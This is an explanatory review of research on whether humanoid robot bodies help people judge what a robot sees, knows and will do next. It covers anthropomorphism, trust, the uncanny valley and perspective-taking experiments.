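# Whether human-like bodies help people understand what AI systems perceive and do

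## The question and the terms it needs

A humanoid is a robot with a broadly human layout, usually a head, a torso and two arms, and often two legs. Waseda University in Tokyo built an early one, WABOT-1, in the 1970s, and manufacturers now ship tens of thousands a year. Most arguments for this shape concern what the robot can do, but some designers and philosophers argue that a human-like body makes an AI system easier to understand, because people already know how to read a human body.

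Suppose a person in a kitchen asks a humanoid robot for a cup. One is on the counter, half hidden by a kettle. The robot turns its head towards the counter and stops. The person can't yet tell whether it has seen the cup or what it will do next. It might reach past the kettle, walk round for a better view, open the cupboard or stand still. With a human helper, the person would judge both almost without noticing, from the helper's eyes, the turn of the shoulders and the start of the reach. The humanoid has parts that resemble eyes, shoulders and arms, but the same inferences may not hold for it.

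### Form, sensors and program

A designer can decide separately whether to make a machine's outer form, its sensors and its control program human-like. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects designs that mix human-like and other features to become normal. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he predicts that within fifteen years people will use the word "humanoid" for machines with wheels for feet, one to three arms, eyes that use active light or see at frequencies humans can't, and extra eyes in the hands.

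Other researchers want a robot's sensors to match its human-like body. In *Anthropomorphism*, a review of human-likeness in robots, Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues (2015) report the proposal that a robot needs two cameras in place of eyes and two microphones in place of ears to perceive the world as people do and interact with them in a human way. They also give an example of a robot whose form doesn't match its inner workings. When the android Data of *Star Trek* emerges from the bottom of a lake without diving gear, the audience is surprised because his human-like body seemed to need oxygen.

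A kitchen robot might have moulded plastic eyes on its head and a camera in its chest. The camera's field of view is the angle of the scene it covers at one moment, so whether a cup is in view depends on where the chest is facing, even if the head is turned elsewhere. A perceptual belief is what a machine takes to be true of its surroundings based on its sensors. If the software merges the cup with the kettle, the robot has no perceptual belief about a cup, even when the cup is in plain view.

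The program is now often a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further to produce actions. The result is a policy, π(A | o), which assigns a probability to each possible short run of upcoming movements, A, given the observation, o. The observation consists of the camera images, the instruction in words and the state of the robot's body.

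Most of these models receive input only from the present moment. A cup that left the camera's view two seconds ago is no longer in the input unless the developers added a memory. Their competence can also be narrower than it looks. Kadam and Parsa describe a test on OpenVLA and π0, two models from 2024 that scored above 90% on a standard set of simulated tasks. Both fell to zero when the testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, while the later π0.5 still scored 38% on one group of tasks. Someone who had watched such a robot fetch a cup from the left of the sink would reasonably expect it to fetch one from the right, but it might fail.

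### The engineering case, and where humanoids work

*Modelling User Preference for Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Appearance* (Strathearn and Ma, 2020) defends realistic humanoids on the grounds that the face is the most natural interface for communication and that the human body is the most effective form for moving through man-made places. These claims need different evidence, and only the one about the face concerns understanding.

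The claim about man-made places is part of the engineering case for humanoids. Doors, stairs and tools suit human bodies, so a machine of the same shape could take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Another argument is that a human shape helps with training. Figure, an American manufacturer, says its robots can learn directly from everyday video of people because they share human viewpoints and ways of moving. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 model learned in part from 20,000 hours of first-person human video. The method has had some success. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of their trials at household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour.

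Brooks objects that video leaves out touch and force, which human dexterity depends on. In a conversation that AIhub (2026) published in November, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said humanoids are rarely the right solution for an application today. A wheeled robot, for example, has a stable base and needs much simpler planning than a humanoid to move a block. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol would rather see many specialised robots working together.

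Settling that dispute would not help the person at the table understand the robot. A robot could climb stairs perfectly and still leave people unsure what it had seen. The engineering case is relevant to understanding in one way, because a robot that learned to reach from human video may reach as people do, which might make its reach easier to interpret.

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Over 60% went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Using Counterpoint's data, Eastmoney reported in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) that the year's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, and that parks, shops and other public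 places accounted for most of the latest growth.

Other counts differ. TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100 for the first half and puts more than 70% of them in industrial and commercial use, perhaps because that category includes shops and paid performances. Not every robot that ships is put to work, either. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were in place worldwide in 2025 and at most a few thousand were working. Still, if growth is coming from parks and shops, many of the people who meet a humanoid will be customers and passers-by with no training and only a minute or two to work out what it is doing.

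### What counts as understanding

Zlotowski and colleagues write that untrained people can understand a human-like machine and predict its behaviour, which they list among its practical benefits. They apply the point to industrial robots as well as to toys. Their review summarises the psychological theory behind it, by Epley and colleagues. According to this theory, people know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they explain an unfamiliar agent in human terms until they have an adequate mental model of it.

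A mental model is a person's working picture of what a machine can sense, what it knows and what it will do. On this theory, a human-like body gives people their first mental model of the machine. But Kopecka and Such (2025) note in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* that when people have the wrong mental model of a robot's perceptual and cognitive capacities, they find its behaviour harder to predict and communication with it fails.

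Two kinds of test can show whether an observer's picture of the robot is right. An experimenter can stop the robot partway through a movement, ask the observer what it will do next, and check the answer by letting the robot continue. The experimenter can also ask what the robot sees or knows, and check the answer against the camera image and the software's record. Understanding the robot here means answering these questions correctly.

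Judging what the robot sees requires perspective taking, which means working out what another agent can see (level 1) or how a thing looks from where that agent stands (level 2). The person at the table uses level 1 to decide whether the kettle blocks the robot's view, and level 2 to decide whether the handle points left or right from the robot's side. If the cup has since gone out of view, neither level is enough, because the answer depends on what the robot has stored.

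Judging what a machine will do next often means interpreting its movement. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the machine's goal from the first part of a movement, and roboticists have a formula for it. Predictability is how closely a movement matches what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. For example, if a robot reaching for the left of two cups first swings its hand wide to the left, the movement is legible because an observer can rule out the right cup early. But it is less predictable, because an observer who already knew the goal would expect a straight reach and find the swing odd.

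A designer can also inform people without using the body, by adding an explicit signal. Such a signal serves only to inform, and it can be text, speech, a light or a path projected on the floor.

Confidence, liking and trust are different from understanding. A person can be certain that a robot has seen a cup and be wrong, or grow fond of a robot whose moves they cannot predict. Much of the research measures something other than understanding. In the abstract of his talk *What People See in a Robot* (Robohub, 2018), the psychologist Bertram Malle says a substantial literature has found that human-like appearance affects how much people like and trust a robot and how intelligent they think it is. He does not mention effects on whether people correctly predict what it will do.

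Anthropomorphism also falls short of understanding. It means attributing human mental capacities, such as seeing, wanting and thinking, to something that is not human. In *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, Bhatti and Robert criticize researchers for not separating the designer's use of anthropomorphism from the user's response. Kopecka and Such avoid this confusion by using Kühne and Peter's framework, which treats a human-like look as a possible cause of anthropomorphism but not as part of it. The attribution may be correct. A robot with a working camera and adequate software does see the cup, in the sense that the person cares about. A team at TU Berlin asked 300 people to rate pictures of 251 robots for the capacity to plan, act, sense and feel. Those ratings alone cannot show whether an attribution is correct, because they record what people attribute to a robot on sight,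 whatever sensors it has.

### Measuring how human a robot looks

The Berlin pictures came from the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT). Malle and three colleagues at Brown University built the database, which holds 251 images. It is also the source of the human-likeness score, which rates how human a robot looks on a scale from 0 to 100. According to Communications of the ACM, the team had 98 people rate photographs of 200 robots for human-likeness. More than 1,000 people then recorded which of 18 features each robot had, from eyebrows and fingers to caterpillar tracks. An algorithm related the features to the ratings, so anyone can now estimate a new robot's score by answering 18 questions about it.

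Kopecka and Such chose three robots from across the range of scores. Toyota's Human Support Robot (HSR), which has one arm with a gripper, scores 9.85. Nao, a doll-sized walking robot with a head, arms and legs, scores 45.92. Nadine, an android from Nadia Magnenat Thalmann of the University of Geneva, scores 96.95, the highest in the database.

Nao scores in the middle, although people often cite it as a typical humanoid, because it has the body and the basic face but almost none of the surface look. Malle distinguishes these three components of the score as body and manipulators (torso, arms, legs), facial features (head, eyes) and surface look (skin, eyelashes, signs of gender). The original analysis also had a fourth component, mechanical locomotion, for wheels and treads.

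Robots with different features can therefore get similar scores, and some of those features have nothing to do with perception. A robot with a head, face, nose and eyes scores 23.7, and adding eyebrows raises its score to 30.1 without changing what it sees.

The score does track something people notice. In *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (2022), robots that people likened to humans averaged 47.87, those likened to animals 30.61, and those likened to machines 23.58. The main objection, which Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist at the University of Plymouth, raised with Communications of the ACM, is that cut-out pictures on a white background remove both motion and scale. This is a serious loss in the cup example, because the turn of the head and the start of the reach are motion. A successor, Zhejiang University's *ABOT 2.0*, comes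 closer to the question by measuring how far people believe a robot can receive information and respond to them. Like the original score, though, it relies on images and measures belief.

### Who holds what

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that users infer what a robot perceives and does from its body. The disagreement is about how reliable those inferences are and what else is needed to support them. Zlotowski and colleagues think that human form helps untrained users, but they also say that human-likeness should not be a goal in itself, and cite earlier work that favours fitting the body to the task. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, treats a robot's appearance as a promise about its abilities that the robot has to keep.

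Others emphasise behaviour. Rodolphe Gelin, then chief scientific officer at the European arm of SoftBank Robotics, which made Nao, argued that gestures, attitude and speech do more than looks to make a robot humanoid. Hiroshi Ishiguro, whose androids score around 90, also wants to judge human-likeness through interaction. The researchers who ask for two cameras and two microphones think a human-like exterior is not enough and that the robot must also perceive the world roughly as a person does.

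Rich Walker of Shadow Robot, a British maker of robot hands, suggested a convention in which human-like robots would be the ones that are safe to stand near, while inhuman shapes would mark out hard-working machines, as with tractors and excavators. People would have to learn that convention, and manufacturers would have to keep to it. Kopecka and Such instead look to explanations to help a robot's user build a suitable mental model, but the robot's appearance may already have shaped what kind of explanation the user expects.

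## What a human look leads people to expect and trust

Before a humanoid moves or speaks, people have little except its look to judge it by. From that look, they infer that it has something like a mind and that it can do certain things. The person waiting for the cup mostly needs the inference about abilities to be right, but psychologists have paid more attention to the inference about minds.

### Why people see a mind in a machine

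Much of that research starts from a 2007 theory by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, who proposed that people use what they know about humans to explain unfamiliar agents. That knowledge is one of three factors in their account. The others are the wish to understand a thing well enough to predict and deal with it, which they call effectance, and the wish for company, which they call sociality. *Seeing Minds in Others* (Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, 2016) summarises the evidence on these two motives: people more readily explain a machine by its intentions if they expect to deal with it again, or if they are lonely and have no human company.

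A robot's look affects people by prompting them to apply what they know about humans. Effectance (the need to understand and predict things) and sociality (the need for social connection) are the observer's own motives, so a lonely care home resident and the technician who services the robot may see different amounts of mind in the same face.

Effectance also casts doubt on the idea that seeing a machine in human terms helps people predict it. In the research that Martini and colleagues review, an agent seems to have more of a mind when its behaviour is hard to predict, and people explain that behaviour by intentions when they have no better explanation, for instance because they know little about computers. If the kitchen robot stalls while facing the counter, the person may decide that it is thinking precisely because they don't know what it is doing.

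### Predicting a robot from its beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A person taking the physical stance applies the laws of nature, as when they expect a dropped ball to fall. A person taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. A person taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) quote this method in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, along with Dennett's caveat that it yields a prediction in many but not all cases.

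Dennett liked the example of a chess computer. An opponent can't follow the program's calculations during a game, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. This works whether or not the computer really wants anything, because its goal is known, the whole board is in its input, and its makers built it to choose good moves.

The same assumptions sometimes hold for a household robot. If someone has asked it for a cup, the cup is in plain view and the kitchen resembles the ones in its training data, then "it wants the cup and can see it" is a good guide to what it will do. The guide fails if the robot has not registered the cup, which the next section discusses, or if the program doesn't choose sensible means. The vision-language-action models that failed when testers moved the objects slightly are an example of the second problem, because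 a rational agent that wanted a cup could still get it if it were a little further to the left. Someone who took the design stance, and knew that the model had been trained with the cup in one position, would have been more likely to predict the failure. Even the design stance doesn't help to predict failures caused by a slipping gear or a flat battery.

A human look gives people a reason to take the intentional stance but no evidence that its assumptions hold. Most studies also don't test whether people use the stance to predict what robots do. Datteri (2026) argues that attributing mental states to a robot is independent of attributing rationality to it, and that current research measures only the former. A person might say that the robot "wants" the cup without expecting it to walk round the kettle to get it, and so describe the robot in mental terms without using Dennett's method. Ziemke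 and his co-authors at Linköping University make the related complaint that researchers confuse the intentional stance with the overlapping concepts of folk psychology and theory of mind. The experiments below show much more about how people talk about robots than about how well they predict what robots do.

### What a picture is enough to suggest

Kopecka and Such tested how a robot's looks affect the explanations people expect from it. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of Toyota's one-armed HSR, the doll-sized Nao or the android Nadine. All participants read the same text, which introduced an autonomous robot that helps with household chores. They then read ten things the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for each. The researchers sorted the resulting 1,800 explanations by whether they referred to mental capacities.

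For HSR, 64% did, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation between human-likeness and the number of such explanations per person was positive but weak (ρ = .176, p = .018). Squaring it gives about 0.03, so the choice of robot accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in people's ranks.

Kopecka and Such suggest that the starting level was high because calling the robot autonomous, and asking it to explain itself, already implied that it could perceive and plan. Their coding rules may also have contributed. They counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception, since the robot must have found this out somehow, and "To keep the plant healthy" as a reference to desire. A person could write either sentence about a machine without thinking it had much of a mind.

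People did not refer to perception, the part of their answers that matters most for the cup, reliably more often when the robot looked more human (ρ = .075). Explanations that named a human sense, such as "It saw creases in the fabric", had almost no correlation with human-likeness (ρ = .003). People used machine language, such as saying that the robot had scanned something or that its sensors had been triggered, significantly more often for HSR than for Nao or Nadine. Kopecka and Such suspect that people use this wording to resist anthropomorphism while accepting that the robot reacts to its surroundings. Thinking in terms of sensors may also be more useful, because it gives people a reason to ask where the sensors are and what they cover.

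Participants also described the robot in three words, and its look had a clearer effect on these descriptions. Words for human characteristics, such as "friendly", appeared 17 times for HSR, 38 for Nao and 44 for Nadine. But "intelligent" and its synonyms appeared 12, 5 and 9 times, in the same order, and "autonomous" or "independent" appeared 12, 12 and 10 times. In this sample, a more human look made a robot seem more like a person without making it seem more capable.

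These numbers are weak evidence, partly because only one robot stood for each level of human-likeness. A difference between Nao and Nadine could come from size, apparent sex or any other difference between the two pictures. Kopecka and Such also call the study exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests. Of the 20 correlations they report for the explanations, four have p-values below the usual threshold of .05, and chance alone would produce about one. A strict correction would lower the threshold to .0025, and none of the four would pass. The result about sensor language has stronger support from a separate test (p < .001), although that test counts individual explanations, and each person supplied ten.

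Martini and colleagues had earlier found a quite different pattern. They blended a photograph of a mechanical robot head into one of a humanoid head, and the humanoid head into a human face, in steps of 10%. In their first experiment, 160 people rated each image on a seven-point scale for whether it looked alive, had a mind, would feel pain if it fell, liked to spend time with friends and would be interesting to talk to. Between the mechanical head and the humanoid one, the ratings rose by only 0.01 to 0.05 points a step. Once the image was more than about 25% human, they rose by 0.35 to 0.59 points a step, with the rating for pain rising fastest.

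In the second experiment, 158 people answered 39 questions, and the steps were 20%. The breakpoint was at about 50% human, compared with 25% in the first experiment, which makes it hard to treat either figure as a property of human perception. In the first experiment, a smooth curve also fitted the ratings almost as well as two straight lines with a break between them (74.1 for the curve and 73.8 for the lines, where lower is better). In the second, the lines fitted much better (74 against 142). The flat stretch appears in both experiments, and it applies to most humanoids on sale, which look no more human than the humanoid head. On this evidence, making a plainly robotic head look somewhat more human does little to convince people that it has a mind.

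Kopecka and Such's participants gave mental explanations for the actions of HSR, a plain robot, whereas Martini's participants gave plain robots low ratings for having a mind. One difference is that Martini's participants saw only faces, while Kopecka and Such's read about a robot doing housework. Kopecka and Such also point to the form of the question. Martini asked people directly whether a machine had a mind, which encourages them to stop and think. People asked to explain why the robot watered the plant can use ordinary words for action, which are mostly mental.

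### The same body behaving differently

A robot's actual behaviour might have a stronger effect than a description of housework. A team at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa tested this in three experiments with 119 people and iCub, a humanoid the size of a small child. They used a questionnaire that Marchesi and colleagues introduced in 2019. It shows photographs of iCub in everyday scenes, and for each scene the participant moves a slider between a wholly mechanical explanation of what the robot is doing (scored 0) and a wholly mental one (scored 100).

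Participants filled in half of the questionnaire, sat beside iCub to watch three short documentary clips, and then filled in the other half. For some, iCub introduced itself, asked their name, looked them in the eye and reacted to the films with sounds and facial expressions of sadness, awe or happiness. For others, it made repetitive movements, beeped and talked about calibrating its joints. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* describes repeating two of the experiments in Singapore and compares the results.

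| Country | iCub's behaviour | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Human-like | 41.7 | 54.1 |
| Italy | Machine-like | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Singapore | Human-like | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| Singapore | Machine-like | 43.9 | 43.0 |

All four groups' scores began somewhat on the mechanical side, although iCub has a face, arms and hands. A few minutes with the robot raised the score when it behaved like a human, but not when it behaved like a machine. The score rose about half as much in Singapore as in Italy, but the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. The Singapore team also lost 20 of the 72 participants in the human-like group because of mechanical breakdowns and face recognition failures.

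The experiments can't show which part of the behaviour mattered, because they combined conversation, eye contact and emotion. They also don't compare iCub with a robot of another shape, so they don't measure how much the body contributed. Other work suggests that both behaviour and appearance matter. In *Beyond human-likeness*, 42 people played games against a human, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical robot and a computer algorithm. They attributed more mind to the more human-like opponents, but how social an opponent seemed mattered at least as much. Abubshait and Wiese (2017) varied appearance and behaviour separately in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine* and found that the two affected different aspects of the interaction.

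In the iCub study, the robot used the cameras in its eyes to find participants' faces, but its emotional reactions to the films were staged. The experimenters had programmed each reaction to occur at the climax of the clip, an actor had recorded the sounds, and a hidden operator ran the conversation. Participants therefore shifted towards explaining the robot's behaviour in mental terms even though it understood nothing of what was on the screen. A participant who predicted from iCub's sadness that it would react to a different sad film would have been wrong.

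### When the robot falls short

Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks people will not accept a robot unless it does what its appearance leads them to expect, or slightly more. People expect a low disc on wheels to clean the floor and do little else. They expect much more of a robot with a face and five-fingered hands, such as being able to find a cup behind a kettle, pick it up by the handle and notice if it is dirty.

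Kopecka and Such's word counts are slight evidence against part of this, since Nadine did not strike people as more intelligent than HSR. But survey respondents looking at a photograph may hold back a judgement they would make with the machine in front of them. Brooks is also mainly concerned with what happens once people use the machine.

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a humanoid starts to make mistakes. Their paper, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, combined brain measurements, hormone samples, questionnaires and a record of people's decisions. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh"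 with half of the men, and spoke the same words without moving with the other half.

In each of three sessions, each man chatted with Pepper, chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different item and criticised the ranking, and the man could change his mind. Pepper's arguments made sense in the first two sessions, but in the last it interrupted, wandered off the subject and defended its choices with bad logic.

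Trust then fell sharply for both versions, and Pepper's influence over the men's decisions fell by more than half. With the expressive robot, activity also rose in two regions at the front of the brain, one that registers broken expectations and another that people use to work out what others intend. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding, were higher in the men who trusted the expressive robot less. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, interpret this as vigilance. They suggest that people took the motionless robot's errors for malfunctions and the expressive robot's for bad manners.

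It is not entirely clear whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust declined faster and more dramatically with the expressive version. Ayaz and colleagues write only that errors damaged trust with or without expressiveness, and that the difference was in how the brain responded. Exploratory analyses linked brain activity, through oxytocin and distrust, to ignored advice, but only with the expressive robot. In the main sequence the bad session always came last, so tiredness could have played a part, although Topoglu and colleagues report small supporting effects from checks in which the order varied. All the participants were young men. Both groups met the same Pepper robot, so the experiment tested expressive behaviour and can't show what the robot's human-like shape added.

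The men were sensible to lose trust in Pepper and stop taking its advice once the advice became bad. It would have been a mistake for a man who found Pepper rude to doubt an unrelated ability, such as carrying a tray, or for the men to keep following a charming Pepper after its arguments had become weak. The experiment found no sign that charm protected the robot's influence in this way. De Visser, one of the researchers, told George Mason University that people's trust in a robot "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized".

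The opposite failure is overtrust, in which people rely on a robot beyond what it can do. In the best-known demonstration, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire alarm in 2016 with a non-humanoid guide robot that had wheels and two pointing arms. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched the same robot guide badly a few minutes earlier. People can evidently overtrust a machine that has no human face. A humanoid body might make the problem worse, as Brooks's argument implies, but neither the guide robot nor Pepper is a test of that.

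### Liking, eeriness and performance

The results of a single experiment with one robot may be accidental. Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch searched more than 4,800 articles for a meta-analysis and pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. They included human-like movement, communication and descriptions as well as looks. Technische Universität Berlin's *Friend or Tool?* (2021) reports that human-like design improved how people perceived robots, for example as likeable or intelligent. Across all the studies, it also improved people's attitudes, feelings and behaviour towards robots.

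For more specific outcomes, however, the researchers found no evidence that human-like design made robots seem safer or improved performance when people and robots worked on a task together. They say the evidence does not support the common assumption that human-like design is essential for trust and acceptance. In earlier experiments, they had found that it could lower trust in industrial settings by disguising the fact that the robot is a tool.

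So there is better evidence that human-likeness makes robots liked than that it makes them trusted, and it has no demonstrated benefit for joint performance. Performance is the outcome closest to understanding, because two partners who can predict each other should work together better. But it is an indirect measure, since a person might understand the robot perfectly and still be slowed down by a clumsy gripper. A benefit may still exist, and Roesler and her colleagues say that considerable gaps remain. They did find that human-like features worked best when they served the task, as when a robot's eyes move to signal what it is processing.

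*Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (2021), a meta-analysis of customers' intention to use service robots, found that the effect of human-likeness varied with the robot's apparent gender and the kind of service.

Even the effect on liking may not continue all the way to a fully human look. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until just short of a human appearance, where liking drops sharply and the robot seems eerie. He called this drop the uncanny valley. Kopecka and Such's participants used words like "eerie" and "unsettling" three times for HSR, three times for Nao and 14 times for Nadine, which fits Mori's idea. Nadine was the only android in the study, though, so the eeriness could be due to something particular to Nadine or its photograph.

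In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs pooled 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. Liking rose with human-likeness from low to medium levels. They could not tell whether it fell again at higher levels, because so few of the studies had used highly human-like robots. The rise in Mori's curve is therefore better supported than the valley, at least for robots.

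Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*, compared the measures researchers use to study the uncanny valley. Ratings of eeriness, familiarity and aesthetics were among the measures that showed the effect most strongly, as were indirect measures such as how long people look at a face, whether they avoid it and how long they take to categorise it. None of these measures tests whether people can predict what a robot will do, and an eerie robot could in principle be easy to predict.

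Eeriness might still hinder understanding by making people less willing to talk to the robot. Kopecka and Such's participants were less likely to expect a human-like robot to explain an action by saying that the user had asked for it. The researchers suggest that people may feel uneasy about such a robot, or may see it as a social being and hesitate to give it orders. If either explanation is right, users may ask an android fewer questions and give it fewer commands than they would a plain machine, and so learn less about what it can do. The correlation is one of the four that a strict correction would remove, so this idea still needs testing.

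### Whether a human look deceives

Some critics object to human-like design on moral grounds. In 2010, a group of British researchers convened by two UK research councils drew up five principles of robotics. According to one, robots are manufactured artefacts, designers should not make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write the principles, went further in her essay *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), arguing that humanising robots leads people to make bad decisions about where to put their resources and whom to hold responsible.

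The principle concerns exploitation and does not ban human-like robots. A designer could give a robot a face and still make it obvious that the robot is a machine, as it already is to most users of a white plastic humanoid.

Defenders of social robots reply that people can treat a robot socially without being deceived. In *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer compare a robot to a puppet, whose audience responds to the character while knowing that somebody made it out of cloth. Dennett's stance allows for this too, since two people who attribute the same goal to a robot will make the same prediction even if only one of them thinks it has a mind. The findings fit this view fairly well. People gave robotic faces low ratings when Martini and colleagues asked about minds, but they used mental words when Kopecka and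 Such asked for explanations.

This is a persuasive answer, for most adults, to the charge that users mistake robots for persons. It is less persuasive for young children and people with dementia, the vulnerable users the British principle refers to. It also doesn't address mistakes about a robot's abilities. A puppet's audience knows that its button eyes see nothing, but iCub has cameras in its eyes, so the people who sat beside it had every reason to suppose that it had watched the film, even though they knew it was a machine. Reminding them that it was a machine would not have corrected this mistake, because what they needed to know was that its reactions were on a timer.

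## Judging what a robot can see and what it knows

To judge what a robot has seen, an observer first has to adopt its viewpoint and notice, for example, that a kettle is blocking its view. The observer then has to work out what the robot perceives from there, which depends on its camera, software and memory.

An observer can adopt a robot's viewpoint accurately and still misjudge what the robot perceives. For example, people can tell what a shop-window dummy is facing, even though the dummy sees nothing. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people adopt a robot's viewpoint, but far fewer on whether they then judge its perception correctly.

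### Three tests of viewpoint

The 6/9 number task tests level 2 perspective taking, which is working out how a thing looks from someone else's position. A participant names a single digit on a table. A 9 looks like a 6 from the far side, and when someone is sitting there, participants answer more slowly and are more likely to say "6", even though nobody has asked them to consider the other person.

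*Human-like interactions prompt people to take a robot's perspective* describes a version with a robot across the table. Each participant saw one picture or short video in which the robot looked elsewhere, looked at the digit, or looked at it and touched it. In the videos, more people read the number from the robot's side when the robot looked at the digit than when it looked elsewhere, whether or not it also touched the digit. In the still pictures, the robot's behaviour made no significant difference.

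The dot-counting task, which Samson and colleagues introduced in 2010, tests level 1 perspective-taking, the ability to judge whether someone else can see something at all. The participant sees a drawing of a room where a figure faces one of the side walls. The walls have up to three dots, and the participant checks whether a given number matches the number of dots they can see themselves. On some trials there are dots behind the figure, so it faces fewer dots than the participant sees. People are slower and make more mistakes on those trials, although the figure is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists call this an altercentric intrusion, because someone else's view interferes with the participant's own.

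The avatar-Simon task builds on an older finding that people press a left-hand key faster when the object they are responding to is on their left, even if only its colour should decide which key they press. In the avatar version, coloured squares appear above or below the centre of the screen, so they are neither left nor right for the participant. A figure beside them is turned 90 degrees, which puts one square on its left and the other on its right. If participants press the left key faster for a square on the figure's left, they have registered the figure's left and right, although the task doesn't require it.

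Each task's results can also be explained without assuming that participants think about what the figure sees. Currie, McDonough and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, point out that someone who knows that a 6 looks like a 9 from the other side can give the robot's answer without picturing its view. In the dot task, the figure may just draw attention to one wall, as an arrow would. *Perspective Taking and Avatar-Self Merging* reports the avatar-Simon effect with a robot that had two arms but no head, so participants had no eyes to follow.

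### Whether looks or actions matter

The best case for a human-like body comes from seven studies that Zhao and Malle published in 2022. People spontaneously took the perspective of humanoids such as Nao and Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot with a screen for a face. They did so more often when the robot looked highly human-like, but not when the agent lacked a human appearance. The effect persisted when people found the robot eerie, and even when it obviously had no mind.

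Zhao and Malle propose that responses people have learned to make to humans carry over to anything that looks similar enough, much as a pigeon trained to peck at a yellow light will also peck at an orange one. They call this the mere-appearance hypothesis. If they are right, a designer can get people to adopt a robot's viewpoint by giving the robot a human shape, without persuading anyone that it thinks.

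*Good to see you R2-D2* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that human-like actions matter more. The experiments used figures that were clearly not human. In the first, with 36 people, the figure was a black circle with an eye, a pair of tentacles, or both. After each correct key press, the eye turned towards the coloured square, a tentacle reached for it, or the figure did both. Later experiments used a box with mechanical arms and a camera for a head, then a metal pillar with the same parts. The table gives the delay, in milliseconds, when the figure's viewpoint conflicted with the participant's response or count.

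| Task and figure | Gaze only | Reach only | Gaze and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar-Simon, black circle | Not significant | Not significant | 5 |
| Avatar-Simon, box with camera head | 5 | Not significant | 10 |
| Dot-counting, pillar that raises its camera head | 105 | Not significant | 130 |
| Dot-counting, pillar with its head held still | 127 | Not significant | 175 |

In a further experiment, 48 people saw the box gaze and reach half a second apart. The delay was 10 ms when the gaze came first, but there was no significant delay when the reach came first. Hu and colleagues conclude that people adopt a figure's viewpoint when its action seems to result from what it has perceived.

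Reaction times are better evidence than error rates that people ignore the viewpoint of a machine that doesn't gaze. In the dot-counting experiments, error rates rose from about 3 or 4% to about 14 or 15% when the pillar that only reached faced fewer dots than the participant saw, and they rose by similar amounts for the pillars that gazed. This weakens the claim, because either a reaching arm is enough to cause some interference or dots spread over two walls are harder to count whatever is in the room.

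Other experiments suggest that a camera is enough to prompt visual perspective taking. In *The influence of robot appearance on visual perspective taking* (2023), Wahn and Berio found that both human-like features and a camera affected people's answers in a dot task. In *Humans take the visuospatial perspective of robots and objects* (2025), Wahn and Wiese tested a camera without a robot and found effects as large as those for a robot in their earlier work. They suggest that a camera implies a social presence, and that robot makers could use camera-like features instead of costlier human-like ones. Unlike a moulded face, a visible camera would also show people where the robot's sensor is.

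*People Do not Automatically Take the Level-1 Visual Perspective* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports two dot-counting experiments in which Chinese participants did not automatically process what a humanoid robot could see. Hu and colleagues think this may be because the robot's head and face were a single colour, which made it hard to tell where it was looking.

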